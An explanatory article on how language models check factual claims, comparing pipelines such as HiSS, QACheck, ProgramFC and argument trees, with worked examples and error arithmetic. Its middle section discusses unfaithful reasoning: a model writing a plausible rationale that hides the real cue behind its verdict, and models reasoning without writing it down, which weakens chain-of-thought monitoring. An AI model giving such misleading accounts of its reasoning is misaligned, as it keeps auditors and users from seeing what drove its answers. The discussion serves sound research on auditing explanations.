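# Step-by-step claim checking by language models, and whether the written reasoning explains the verdict

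## Claims, verdicts and written reasoning: the basic ideas

Claim verification is the task of deciding whether evidence supports a statement, refutes it, or leaves it unsettled. Journalists at fact-checking organisations do this by hand, which is slow, so researchers increasingly use large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). A model that checks a claim usually produces a verdict, which is the label it gives the claim, and a rationale, which is the text it writes to reach or explain that verdict. Sahitaj, Maab and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims*, treat both as parts of the task. Readers who see a sensible rationale with a correct verdict tend to assume that the rationale led to the verdict, which is only sometimes true.

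Here is a made-up claim about a made-up city: "The mayor cut the bus budget by 20 percent in 2023, the largest cut in the city's history." The evidence is two entries in the city's accounts. The bus budget fell from 50 to 41 million in 2023, and from 40 to 30 million in 2011. The 2023 cut was 9/50, or 18 percent, and the 2011 cut was 10/40, or 25 percent. A lenient checker might accept 18 percent as 20, but the 2011 cut was larger in both percent and money, so the verdict should be "refuted".

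The claim has several sub-claims, or parts that can be checked separately: that the mayor made the cut, that the cut was 20 percent, and that it was the largest ever. The accounts do not mention the mayor, so the first sub-claim remains undecided. If a routine requires the model to calculate the 2023 percentage before giving a verdict, that calculation is an intermediate check.

### Labels and a typical dataset

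Most research labels claims "supported", "refuted" or "not enough evidence", though practice varies. Sahitaj and colleagues describe how the American site PolitiFact grades claims on six levels from "true" to "pants on fire", while the British organisation Full Fact publishes its reasoning without a rating.

*AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) is a widely used set of 4,568 real claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had examined. One annotator broke each check into questions, about 2.6 per claim, and answered them from web pages. Another annotator, who saw only the questions and answers, gave a verdict and wrote a short justification. The team discarded claims on which the two verdicts still differed after a second round. It also added a fourth label, "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking", for cases where sources disagree or where a literally true statement misleads by omission.

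The dataset's verdicts are somewhat uncertain and mostly "refuted", which matters for anyone who reports accuracy on it. When new annotators redid 100 claims, agreement was 0.619 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Journalists pick dubious claims to check, so "refuted" is the correct verdict for about 62 percent of the test set. The evidence is supposed to predate the claim, but the date filter lets some later material through. Schlichtkrull and colleagues estimated that around 6 percent of answers in the development set came from fact-checking sites.

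### Judging from evidence and judging from memory

A language model can judge a claim using documents in its prompt or knowledge stored in its parameters, the numbers set during training. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) call the first evidence-based fact-checking and the second knowledge-based fact-checking in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*. Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026) study the knowledge-based kind as a separate task in *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval*. In that task, the checker sees only the claim and returns a probability that it is true.

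The same claim can call for different verdicts under the two tasks. Deng and colleagues use the example "Queen is a British rock band formed in London". If the sentence that establishes this is deleted from the source document, a checker working from memory should still answer "supported", but one working from the evidence should answer "not enough evidence", even though the claim is true.

Language models do poorly when they check real-world claims from memory alone. *ClaimCheck* (2025) lists GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, as 53.2 percent accurate on AVeriTeC's development set when given no evidence. InFact, which gives the same model retrieved documents, reached 72.4 percent. Because 61 percent of the claims in that set are labelled "refuted", always answering "refuted" would have been more accurate than GPT-4o without evidence.

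A model told to use only the evidence may still rely on memory. Deng and colleagues asked models for a verdict and the sentences that supported it, deleted those sentences, and asked again, repeating this for four rounds. On FEVER, a set of claims about Wikipedia articles, GPT-4o-mini kept about 45 percent of its original accuracy after the first deletion and about 22 percent after the fourth. The 45 percent is weak evidence of reliance on memory, because other sentences in the document may have supported the same verdict. The 22 percent is harder to explain that way, although a model that cited the wrong sentences each time would have left the right ones in place. A model cannot remember facts about the invented city in the bus-budget claim, but it can still bring expectations to the claim, such as that politicians exaggerate.

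### Why text before the verdict can matter

A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) made the technique popular. The prompts in the paper contained a few worked examples. In one, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, and the question is how many he has now. An ordinary prompt would give only the answer, 11, but these prompts also showed that 2 cans of 3 make 6 and that 5 + 6 = 11. The model then imitated the format on new questions. In the paper's illustration, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6. The model answered 27 when given the ordinary prompt and 9, which is correct, when given the prompt with steps.

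The mechanism is simple enough to write down. Ordinary language models produce text from left to right, and they compute each new token from all the tokens before it. Call the claim and its evidence x, the rationale r and the verdict v. If the rationale comes first, the model draws r from P(r | x) and then v from P(v | x, r), so the rationale is among the inputs to the verdict. If the verdict comes first, the model draws v from P(v | x) and then r from P(r | x, v). Here the written rationale cannot have influenced the verdict, because the verdict was already on the page. (Diffusion language models, which Devasier (2026), in *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, tested on AVeriTeC, refine all positions of a text together, so the order on the page reveals much less.)

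Wei and colleagues tested two variations, and both results fit this account. In one, the model wrote its reasoning after the answer. In the other, it wrote a row of dots in place of reasoning, which gave it extra computation but no content. Both times it did about as well as it did with no reasoning. So the content of reasoning written before the answer seems to have helped, at least on arithmetic problems and in a model from 2022.

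Since then developers have built the habit into the models. A reasoning model is one whose training leads it to produce a long chain of thought before answering, without any request to do so. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company trained an early example, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and reward. For each question the model wrote 16 complete outputs. Each output i earned a reward R_i for a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning and its answer in the required places. Training then made an output more or less likely according to how it compared with the rest of its group:

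A_i = (R_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

The model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, and its chains of thought grew much longer. But A_i applies to the whole output, so a muddled step in an output that ends correctly gets the same credit as a sound one. The reward also does not measure whether the text accurately records how the model reached its answer. The developers deliberately left the reasoning unconstrained, hoping that the model would find better strategies than people would have shown it.

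### Why it need not

The verdict need not depend on the rationale, even though P(v | x, r) conditions on it. The model still has the claim and the evidence in its input when it gives its verdict. If it can get from the two budget entries to "refuted" in one step, it may give that verdict after almost any rationale. The model's leaning towards a verdict can also influence the rationale. The model has processed all of x before it writes the first word, so its internal state may already favour one verdict, and that state then shapes the text. A rationale that justifies a verdict the model reached on other grounds is called a post-hoc rationalization.

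Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) found direct evidence of such early leanings in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, on the internal activations of five fairly small models at the last token before the reasoning began. They scored it by how reliably it ranked cases that would end in "yes" above those that would end in "no", where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On three of their four yes-or-no tasks, the score was nearly always above 0.9. On logical deduction, where written steps improved accuracy most clearly, it was between 0.69 and 0.88. A model with an early leaning can still be influenced by the written reasoning on the same question. When they swapped in a misleading chain of thought on spotting anachronisms, one of the high-scoring tasks, every model changed more than half of its answers.

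The difficulty of the question also seems to matter. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that on easy recall questions, a probe could often read an answer inside two large reasoning models well before their text revealed one. On hard science questions, the answer appeared in the probe and the text at closer to the same time. Checking a claim against two budget entries is probably closer to the easy end. However, *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) showed that in some settings a probe may pick up the word the model is about to write rather than a settled choice. The general trend is still not reassuring, because OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that as models get better at predicting text in their initial training, they also get better at reasoning without writing it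 down.

### Four questions about a rationale

Someone auditing a checker can ask four different things about what it wrote.

- Is the rationale grounded? That is, does the evidence supplied support its factual statements?
- Is it consistent, in the sense of arguing for the verdict the model actually gave?
- Is it convincing to a human reader?
- Is it faithful: does it reflect the process and the factors that produced the verdict?

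The contrast between convincing and faithful explanations comes from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). They define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation "reflects the true reasoning process of the model", and plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to people. They worried that researchers kept measuring plausibility and calling it faithfulness. Their example is a judge who relies on a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, and who takes the attached explanation for the program's real grounds. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in that case, because the judge would trust it without good reason.

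A rationale can pass any three of these tests and fail the remaining one. The following cases, all invented, use the bus-budget claim.

| What the model writes | Verdict | What produced the verdict | Test it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The budget fell 18 percent in 2023. In 2011 it fell from 40 to 28 million, or 30 percent, so 2023 was not the largest cut." | refuted | The model misread 30 as 28, then compared the percentages | grounded |
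| "The cuts were 18 percent in 2023 and 25 percent in 2011. The evidence supports the conclusion that 2023 was not the largest." | supported | The comparison, after which the model labeled its own conclusion instead of the claim | consistent |
| "10/40 > 9/50." | refuted | Exactly that comparison | convincing |
| "The budget fell 18 percent in 2023 and 25 percent in 2011, so 2023 was not the largest cut." | refuted | The speaker's name in the prompt: the model rejects whatever this speaker claims | faithful |

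The mislabeled case is the most contrived of these. In practice, a rationale that contradicts the verdict is a good reason to suspect that something other than the rationale produced the verdict.

The case with the speaker's name is the troubling one because the written reasoning has no visible flaw, so rereading it would not reveal the name's influence. The name is a cue, which is something in the input that is not evidence but may sway the verdict. To detect its influence, an auditor would need an intervention, which is a deliberate change to the input, the rationale or the model's internal state, made to see whether the verdict changes. The auditor could remove the name, or alter the accounts so that the claim's figures are true, and ask the model again.

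Jacovi and Goldberg draw the same lesson about human judges. They argue that people cannot rate an explanation's faithfulness by looking at it, since anyone who already understood the model's reasoning would not need the explanation. They also argue that an explanation can help users make better decisions without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with the highlights, but would learn nothing from them about how the system reached its answers.

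They also call for judging faithfulness by degree rather than as a yes or no. Any explanation in words simplifies the computation behind it, so every explanation would fail a strict standard. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a rationale that leaves out one influence may be incomplete, which is a lesser fault than misdescribing how the model got to its answer. How much omission is acceptable depends on how the rationale will be used. If the speaker's name alone determined the verdict, leaving it out would be hard to justify as simplification.

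In the fact-checking literature, "faithful" very often means "grounded", which can mislead readers. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Produce Faithful Explanations For Fact-checking?*, define faithfulness in a footnote as factual consistency between the explanation and the given evidence. They report that 80 percent of the explanations they got from simple prompts contained invented details. That figure comes from a human check of 20 examples with a 2023-era model, and it measures grounding, not what produced the verdicts. *FaithRL* (2026) uses a "faithfulness" judge that scores a reasoning step 1 if the evidence fully supports it and 0 otherwise. Vazhentsev and colleagues call the claim itself faithful when it agrees with retrieved documents. By any of these definitions, the rationale that hid the speaker's name would count as faithful.

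Monitorability is a weaker requirement than faithfulness. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines it as the degree to which an observer can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. If the model had written "this speaker is usually wrong" but left out the arithmetic it also did, its account of the computation would be incomplete but enough to alert an auditor to the cue.

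## Choosing the form of the routine

A claim-checking routine consists of one or more prompts and some ordinary software that passes text between them. An auditor will want to know what information each step received, and whether the model or a fixed rule turned the results into a verdict. Researchers worked out most of the basic forms in 2023, with models that are now long out of date. The scores they reported are outdated too, but builders still use many of the ideas.

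### One prompt

In the simplest form, the model receives the claim, the evidence and a list of labels, with an instruction to reason first. It writes a chain of thought and then the verdict in a single request. Nothing requires the verdict to follow from the reasoning. *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) used a version with two requests as a baseline for its own method. One request produced the reasoning, and a second took that reasoning as input and produced the verdict.

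Zhang and Gao (2023), in *Towards LLM-based Fact Verification on News Claims*, found that GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, did worse on news claims with this kind of prompt than when it gave the verdict alone. In 60 percent of the 40 wrong verdicts they examined, the model had omitted a check that the claim needed, and in 43 percent it had invented a fact. One claim was that Donald Trump had said he loves war, "including with nukes". The model's reasoning skipped the nuclear part and mentioned pro-war speeches without any specific evidence.

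Both faults could occur in checking the bus-budget claim. A model might work out that the 2023 cut was 18 percent, accept that as close to 20, and answer "supported" without looking at 2011. Or it might look at 2011 and write that the city soon reversed that year's cut, which is not in the accounts. A reader would find the omission harder to catch, because every figure in the rationale would be right.

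### Splitting the claim and searching when unsure

Zhang and Gao designed hierarchical step-by-step prompting, or HiSS, to prevent these two faults. The model receives four worked examples and the claim. It splits the claim into sub-claims and writes a question about one of them. The software then halts the model and asks it to state, yes or no, whether it is confident of the answer. If the model writes "yes", it answers from memory. If it writes "no", the software searches Google for the question, removes fact-checking sites that might give the verdict away, and pastes the top remaining result into the prompt. Every question and answer stays in the prompt, so later questions can build on earlier answers. When the model has no more questions, it picks a label from the list, though the label might not depend on its answers.

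The two faults became much rarer. Among 40 wrong verdicts from HiSS, 13 percent involved an omission and 5 percent an invention, so at least 82 percent had some other cause.

The confidence question saved a lot of searching. On 200 claims, the model wrote 934 questions and declared itself confident about 690, leaving little more than one search per claim. Searching every time improved the score by only about one point. Zhang and Gao take this as a sign that the model judged its own confidence fairly well, but it could also mean that a single search snippet did not add much.

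HiSS would probably make the "largest cut" part of the bus-budget claim a separate sub-claim, so the model would be less likely to omit 2011. The weak point is the confidence question. If the model reports that it is confident about whether the city ever made a larger cut, it answers from memory without checking the 2011 entry.

Splitting and questioning are both still in use. *DecomposeRL* (2026) trains a model to break a claim into a numbered checklist of sub-claims, then to ask and answer questions until it has dealt with every item. The prompt requires the model to answer from the supplied document, not from memory. *OpenFC* (2026), which searches the open web, also requires the model to use its search tools before giving a verdict.

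### Stopping when enough is known

HiSS lets the model stop when it runs out of questions. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *QACHECK*, made stopping a decision of its own. Their routine keeps a list of questions and answers, empty at first, and repeats four steps:

1. The model receives the claim and the list, and answers the question "Can we know whether the claim is true or false now?"
2. If it answers "no", the model writes the next question.
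3. A question-answering module receives only that question, and returns an answer with supporting text.
4. The model receives the claim, the list and the new pair, and decides whether the pair adds anything useful. The software adds useful pairs to the list and discards the others.

When the model answers "yes" at step 1, or after five rounds by default, a final prompt passes the claim and the list to a model that gives the verdict and a rationale. For the claim that sunlight can reach the deepest part of the Black Sea, the useful questions are how deep the sea is and how far light travels through water.

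An auditor of QACheck should look closely at step 3. The module can search Wikipedia, but by default a language model "recites" relevant knowledge and a reader model takes the answer from that text. The supporting text on the screen then looks like a source, although a language model generated it from what it learned in training.

The model may stop too early or too late on the bus-budget claim. After finding that the budget fell by 18 percent, it may judge the evidence sufficient and stop before it reaches 2011. Or it may keep asking who made the cut, which isn't in the accounts, until the five rounds are up. The final step must then choose between "supported" and "refuted", because QACheck has no label for insufficient evidence.

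Later systems have kept this loop more than any other part of the 2023 work. FIRE, a system from 2025, combines the decision to stop and the choice of the next question in one step, in which the model either gives a verdict or issues another search. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) lists three design choices that current systems share: deciding whether the evidence is sufficient, planning the questions explicitly, and using one answer in the next query. It also cites FIRE's developers, who warn that small models repeat nearly identical searches and that forcing extra searches raises the cost without improving accuracy.

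*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) tested a loop of this kind on 63 claims from AVeriTeC. The model requested a second search for only 16 claims and gave its verdict on the other 47 after one search. It got 33 of the 63 claims wrong (47.6 percent accuracy), so at least 17 of the 47 verdicts given after one search were wrong. With evidence that human annotators had collected, the same model got 87.3 percent right. The paper concludes that poor retrieval limits such systems. That seems correct, but the model also seems to have accepted poor evidence as sufficient quite often.

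Newer systems let the model control more of the loop. *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (2026) describes an agent, a model that chooses its own next action. The agent has up to eight rounds to call search tools or run code, then returns a verdict, a confidence level and its reasoning. OpenFC prompts the model to look for evidence on both sides and to stop once it has enough to justify a decision. The model can also report that the evidence conflicts or does not resolve the claim, which QACheck could not do.

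### Answering away from the draft

In HiSS, the model writes each answer with all its earlier text in its context, so an early mistake can affect later answers. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) tried to prevent this in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*. Their method revises a model's own draft and does not label claims, but the idea is easy to apply to claim checking.

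The model first drafts a response to a request, such as a short biography. Given the request and the draft, it then writes questions that would test the draft's facts. If the draft dates the Mexican-American War to 1846–1848, a suitable question is when the war started and ended. In the "factored" version, the software sends each question to the model in a separate prompt that contains neither the draft nor the other answers. The model then receives the request, the draft, the questions and the answers in a final prompt and rewrites the draft. The "factor+revise" version adds a step before the rewriting, in which the model compares each answer with the draft and flags contradictions.

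The separate prompts matter because a model that can see its earlier mistake tends to repeat it. On biographies, the plain draft scored 55.9 out of 100 on an automatic measure of factual accuracy. Writing the questions and answers in one prompt, with the draft in view, raised the score to 60.8, and answering in separate prompts raised it to 63.7. Adding the explicit comparison step produced the largest gain, bringing the score to 71.4.

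The wording of the questions also made some difference. On one set of list questions, checking with open questions ("Where was she born?") gave a precision of 0.22, and checking with yes-or-no questions ("Was she born in Boston?") gave 0.19. Dhuliawala and colleagues noticed that models tend to agree with whatever fact a yes-or-no question contains. The gap is small, and the set had only 55 questions, but using open questions takes little extra effort.

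To use this method on the bus-budget claim, a builder could treat a first verdict and its rationale as the draft. If the draft reads "Supported: the budget fell by about 20 percent, and no larger cut is on record," a good checking question would be "In which year did the bus budget fall by the largest percentage?" A fresh prompt with the accounts but without the draft should produce "2011", and the comparison step should flag the conflict. The routine fails if the model plans questions only about the size of the 2023 cut. The false statement about the record then goes unchecked, and the final rationale looks more trustworthy because it follows a verification step.

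The original experiments used no search, so the model could check claims only against its own memory. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) keeps the separate prompt and adds evidence. The method judges whether an AI agent's behaviour met a set of criteria. An investigator model collects evidence, and a separate checker call examines it without seeing the investigator's history. Software then removes every reference to unverified evidence and rejects any proposed verdict that has no verified evidence left. For criteria with words such as "all" or "none", a positive verdict needs evidence that covers the whole set. A similar rule would suit a claim such as "the largest cut in the city's history", because supporting it requires the complete budget record, even though a single larger cut would refute it.

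### Formulas and programs

The routines described so far pass ordinary prose from step to step. In two others from 2023, the model translates the claim into something closer to logic or code. The model works out the result in one, and a program does so in the other, although the two routines look similar when written out.

*Explainable Claim Verification via Knowledge-Grounded Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang and Shu, 2023) describes a method called FOLK. The model first rewrites a claim as a series of predicates, which are short formal statements such as Won(Lubabalo Kondlo, a silver medal). It joins them with "and", so the claim holds only if every predicate is true. The model then writes a question for each predicate, and Google's top result supplies the answer. Given the predicates, questions and answers, the model marks each predicate true or false, works out whether the whole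 formula is true, gives a verdict and writes an explanation. No separate program evaluates the logic, so the model could mark one predicate false and still call the claim supported.

The paper's showcase example contains a different error. The claim is that the 2012 SportAccord World Mind Games were inaugurated in July 2011. The search result gives December 2011, and the model correctly marks that predicate false and rejects the claim. But its closing explanation gives the date as December 2012, which the search result does not support.

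*Fact-Checking Complex Claims with Program-Guided Reasoning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced ProgramFC, a system that computes the final verdict by running a program instead of asking the model to decide. Codex, an OpenAI model trained on computer code, receives 20 example claims with their programs and writes a program for the new claim. A program can use three functions. Question returns an answer, Verify returns true or false for a simple statement, and Predict combines earlier results with "and", "or" and "not". An interpreter runs the lines in order, using a smaller language model, FLAN-T5, to carry out Question and Verify. The value of the last line is the verdict. To guard against a bad program, the system can generate five programs and take a majority vote of their verdicts.

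A program for the bus-budget claim might look like this:

```
cut_2023 = Question("By what percentage did the bus budget fall in 2023?")
fact_1   = Verify("{cut_2023} is about 20 percent.")
earlier  = Question("What was the largest earlier cut to the bus budget?")
fact_2   = Verify("{cut_2023} is larger than {earlier}.")
label    = Predict(fact_1 and fact_2)
```

If every step works, the variables are 18 percent, true, 25 percent and false, and the label is "false". But the second question does not ask for a percentage, so FLAN-T5 might answer "10 million" and then judge 18 to be larger than 10. The label would then be "true", though an auditor could find the faulty line in seconds. The program also never checks whether the mayor made the cut. This does not change the label here, because the comparison with 2011 already refutes the claim. If the 2011 cut had been smaller, the program would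 have returned "true" without checking that part of the claim.

Pan and colleagues sorted 300 of ProgramFC's wrong verdicts in a similar way. The claims came from HoVer, a dataset whose claims each require two, three or four steps of reasoning across Wikipedia articles. For two-step claims, 71 percent of the errors occurred because the program was correct but its questions got wrong answers. For four-step claims, 77 percent came from the program itself, usually because its structure was wrong. None of the programs had a syntax error, so the interpreter ran the incorrect ones without raising an error.

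Both methods suit claims whose wording shows the steps needed to check them. "Aristotle couldn't have used a laptop" is short, but checking it requires comparing two dates that the claim doesn't mention, and Codex struggled to write correct programs for claims like that. ProgramFC also returns only true or false, so it has no label for claims that the evidence neither supports nor refutes.

Few recent systems write whole programs, but some keep parts of the approach. The agent in *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* can run code for claims that a calculation would settle, although the model still issues the verdict. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) keeps the fixed rule that a claim is supported only if all its sub-claims are. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) instead has a language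 model combine the sub-claim results, and *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) averages the scores of the claim and at most two sub-claims.

### Arguments with scores

Some claims do not split into parts. Freedman and colleagues give the example that it is a good idea to drink milk when you have a cough. One can still argue for this claim because milk is a traditional remedy, and against it because no scientific study confirms it. Their argumentative language models, or ArgLLMs, build a tree of such arguments and calculate the verdict from it.

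The model writes one short argument for the claim and one against it. In a deeper tree, it does the same for each of those arguments. Each argument then goes into a new prompt with the statement it supports or attacks, and the model gives it a base score between 0 and 1 for how convincing it is. The claim also gets a base score, either a neutral 0.5 or the model's own estimate. Only these scores pass to the next step, where a formula called DF-QuAD combines them from the bottom of the tree upwards. The software labels the claim true if its final strength is above 0.5.

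The formula has two stages. It first merges the strengths v₁ to vₙ of all the arguments on one side:

F(v₁, …, vₙ) = 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂) … (1 − vₙ)

Call the result S for the supporting side and A for the attacking side, and let b be the claim's base score. The final strength of the claim is

b + (1 − b)(S − A) if S is at least as large as A, and

b − b(A − S) if A is larger.

The smallest tree has three arguments, counting the claim itself. For the bus budget, the supporting argument could be that spending fell by 18 percent in 2023, close to the claimed 20, and the model might score it 0.6. The attacking argument could be that the 2011 cut was larger, with a score of 0.9. The claim starts at a neutral 0.5 and ends at 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.6) = 0.35, so the label is "false".

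The arithmetic is reliable, but the scores may not be. If the model had given the supporting argument 0.95, because the 18 percent figure is so well documented, the claim would have ended at 0.525 and counted as true. The 2011 figure disproves the claim however strong the supporting argument is, but the formula only compares the strengths of the two sides. Repetition can also change the verdict. Three restatements of the supporting argument, each scored 0.6, combine to 1 − 0.4³ = 0.936. That is more than the opposing argument's 0.9, so the claim would again count as true, at 0.518.

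When the model also estimates the claim's base score, its unexplained opinion of the claim enters the calculation. The lead example in Freedman and colleagues is a claim that Spain once banned Kepler's works. The supporting argument scores 0.85, the attacking one 0.70, and the claim ends at 0.75. With a neutral base score of 0.5, the formula would give 0.575, so the model must have started from about 0.71. Most of the rise above 0.5 therefore came from the base score rather than the arguments. However, a user who disagrees with any score can change it and recalculate. In another of their examples, lowering the score of one badly reasoned attacking argument from 0.9 to 0.5 corrected a wrong verdict.

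Later systems kept the formula but changed its inputs or how they interpret the result. *MArgE* (2025) uses several models to build trees, then merges the trees. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) adds training and an "uncertain" label, which makes sense for claims with a final score near 0.5.

Wadhwa, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *ART*, published in January 2026, doubted that a model can score arguments well one at a time. ART adds a judge, preferably a stronger model than the one that wrote the arguments. The judge scores each argument, then receives every pairing of a supporting with an attacking argument and picks the stronger. A statistical model of contests, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the results into a relative strength θ for each argument. It assumes that argument i beats argument j with probability θᵢ / (θᵢ + θⱼ), and ART scales the strengths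 so that they add up to 1. The system then blends θ with the original score τ,

new score = (1 − λ)τ + λθ,

with λ usually set to 0.5, and puts the new scores into the DF-QuAD formula.

The main experiments used just one argument on each side, and in a tree that small the comparison between them largely determines the verdict. The winner gets θ = 1 and the loser gets 0. In the bus-budget example, if the attacking argument wins, its score becomes 0.95, the supporting argument's becomes 0.30, and the claim falls to 0.175. If the judge wrongly prefers the supporting argument, its score becomes 0.80, the attacking argument's becomes 0.45, and the claim rises to 0.675. With λ at 0.5, the winner's new score is never below 0.5 and the loser's is never above it, so if the claim starts at 0.5, as it does in the paper's illustration, the verdict follows the judge's pick. The judge is told to give only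 its pick, so there is no written rationale for the step that decides the verdict.

Wider trees reduce the effect of any single comparison, but they take more computation. With two arguments on each side and two levels, ART has to write and score 20 arguments and make 20 comparisons.

### Cost, inspection and decision

A program is the easiest form to audit for a claim that is mostly arithmetic and comparison, like the bus-budget one, because each value is on its own line. A claim that needs evidence from the web calls for a loop that decides when to stop searching, and the auditor should first check the cases where it stopped early. Argument trees are better reserved for claims that do not break into parts. The costs below are for the original systems.

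| Form | Cost per claim | What an auditor can inspect | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt | One call | One chain of thought | The model |
| HiSS | About five questions and one search | Sub-claims, answers, and which answers came from a search | The model |
| QACheck | Four steps a round, up to five rounds, then the verdict | Each question and answer, and each decision to stop or go on | The model |
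| Chain-of-Verification | A draft, a plan and a revision, plus one or two calls per question | The draft, the separate answers and any flagged conflicts | The model, by rewriting its draft |
| FOLK | About 20 cents in 2023 | Predicates, search results and a true or false for each | The model, guided by a formula |
| ProgramFC | Four to five times the computing time of a direct check | The program and the value of every variable | A fixed rule |
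| ArgLLM | Four or five calls for the smallest tree | Arguments and their scores | A formula, from the model's scores |
| ART | Five calls for the smallest tree | Arguments, scores and the winner of each comparison | A formula, though in the smallest tree the judge's pick settles it |

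## Splitting a claim and combining the answers

HiSS, FOLK and ProgramFC all split a claim into parts, so each has to turn several answers into one verdict. The usual rule is that the verdict is "supported" only if every part earns that label. Zheng and Lee (2025), in *Reasoning-CV*, write it as

V = v₁ ∧ v₂ ∧ … ∧ vₙ,

where v₁ to vₙ are the true-or-false answers for the parts and ∧ means "and". With a third label, the natural extension is that one false part refutes the claim, and if there is none, one undecided part leaves the claim undecided. That is why the undecided sub-claim about the mayor does not affect the bus-budget verdict.

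The rule gives the right verdict if the parts together mean the same as the claim and the checker judges each part correctly, but either condition can fail.

### What makes a good sub-claim

A good sub-claim can be checked without the original text, and a good set of sub-claims covers the whole claim without adding to it. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* gives similar criteria, and also includes the requirement that each sub-claim be of a size that the checker handles well.

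In *Decomposition Dilemmas*, Hu, Long and Wang (2024) looked at cases that a checker judged correctly when given the whole text but incorrectly after a language model had split it. They sorted the splitting errors into four kinds.

| Error | The text | What the split did |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | France cancelled 183 Pakistanis' visas because Imran Khan had criticised President Macron | Kept the cancelled visas and dropped the reason |
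| Ambiguity | Robert Koch discovered the tuberculosis bacterium in 1882 | Dated the discovery of "the bacterium" without naming it |
| Over-splitting | Development of the Su-57 aircraft met delays and budget limits | Listed the challenges, the delays and the budget limits separately |
| Altered meaning | Ferdinand Marcos and José Rizal founded the World Bank | Stated that they did not |

These errors push the verdict in different directions. If France cancelled the visas for some other reason, the claim is false but both remaining parts are true, so the checker accepts it. The altered World Bank claim also comes out as "supported", because the new parts are true. Over-splitting mostly leads the checker to reject true claims, because each extra part gives it another chance to do so. In an example from Zheng and Lee, GPT-4o split the claim that Cristiano Ronaldo and his team lost all their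 international matches, and added the part that Ronaldo has a team. This addition seems redundant, because the other part still contained the whole claim, though Zheng and Lee say that it changes the meaning.

A splitter could easily drop the year from the bus-budget claim and write "The bus budget fell by at least 20 percent", which the 2011 entry supports.

Estimates of how often splitting goes wrong depend on what counts as an error. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two authors checked 410 machine-made sub-claims by hand. Only one misstated its source, and 13 (3.2 percent) made no sense on their own. They did not count redundant sub-claims as errors. Hu and colleagues did, and found over-splitting common in both methods they examined. FActScore, which is designed to produce single facts, over-split more, while VeriScore, which keeps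 only checkable statements, more often dropped context. Human raters in *Distill and Align* also found that FActScore's sub-claims overlapped heavily, and one of those sub-claims was that 12 February 2025 is a date.

Hu and colleagues repaired some of the damage by having a model criticise and revise each split before checking began. On FELM, a set of ChatGPT answers, this raised accuracy with FActScore from 57.9 to 67.0 percent, slightly above the 65.3 percent for unsplit answers.

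### How errors add up

Suppose a claim has five parts and the checker misjudges each with probability 0.05, independently of the others. The checker accepts a true claim only if it judges all five parts correctly, which has probability 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.774, so it wrongly refutes about 22.6 percent of such claims.

Now suppose that exactly one of the five parts is false. The checker accepts the claim only if it misses the false part and passes the four true ones:

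0.05 × 0.95⁴ = 0.041, or about 4.1 percent.

It can also miss the false part and reject a true one:

0.05 × (1 − 0.95⁴) = 0.009, or about 0.9 percent.

In that case the verdict is right but the reason for it is wrong. Overall, the checker gives the right verdict on 95.9 percent of these false claims but judges all five parts correctly on only 77.4 percent. A test set made up mostly of false claims, such as AVeriTeC, will therefore overstate how well the rule works on true claims.

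Errors on the parts of one claim are unlikely to be independent, because the same model usually judges them all from much the same evidence. In an extreme case, the checker might reject every part of 5 percent of claims, pass every part of another 5 percent, and make no other mistakes. Each part would still have a 5 percent chance of error, but the checker would now wrongly refute only 5 percent of true claims and accept 5 percent of claims with one false part. At this error rate, whatever the correlation, the checker wrongly refutes between 5 and 25 percent of true five-part claims and wrongly accepts at most 5 percent of false ones. Correlation can therefore change the error rate a lot for true claims, but not very much for false ones.

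### When some parts matter more

The all-parts rule treats a slightly wrong number like a complete falsehood. If the 2011 cut had never happened and the accounts named the mayor, the bus-budget claim would be right about who made the cut and about the record. A strict checker would still refute it because the cut was 18 percent and the claim says 20.

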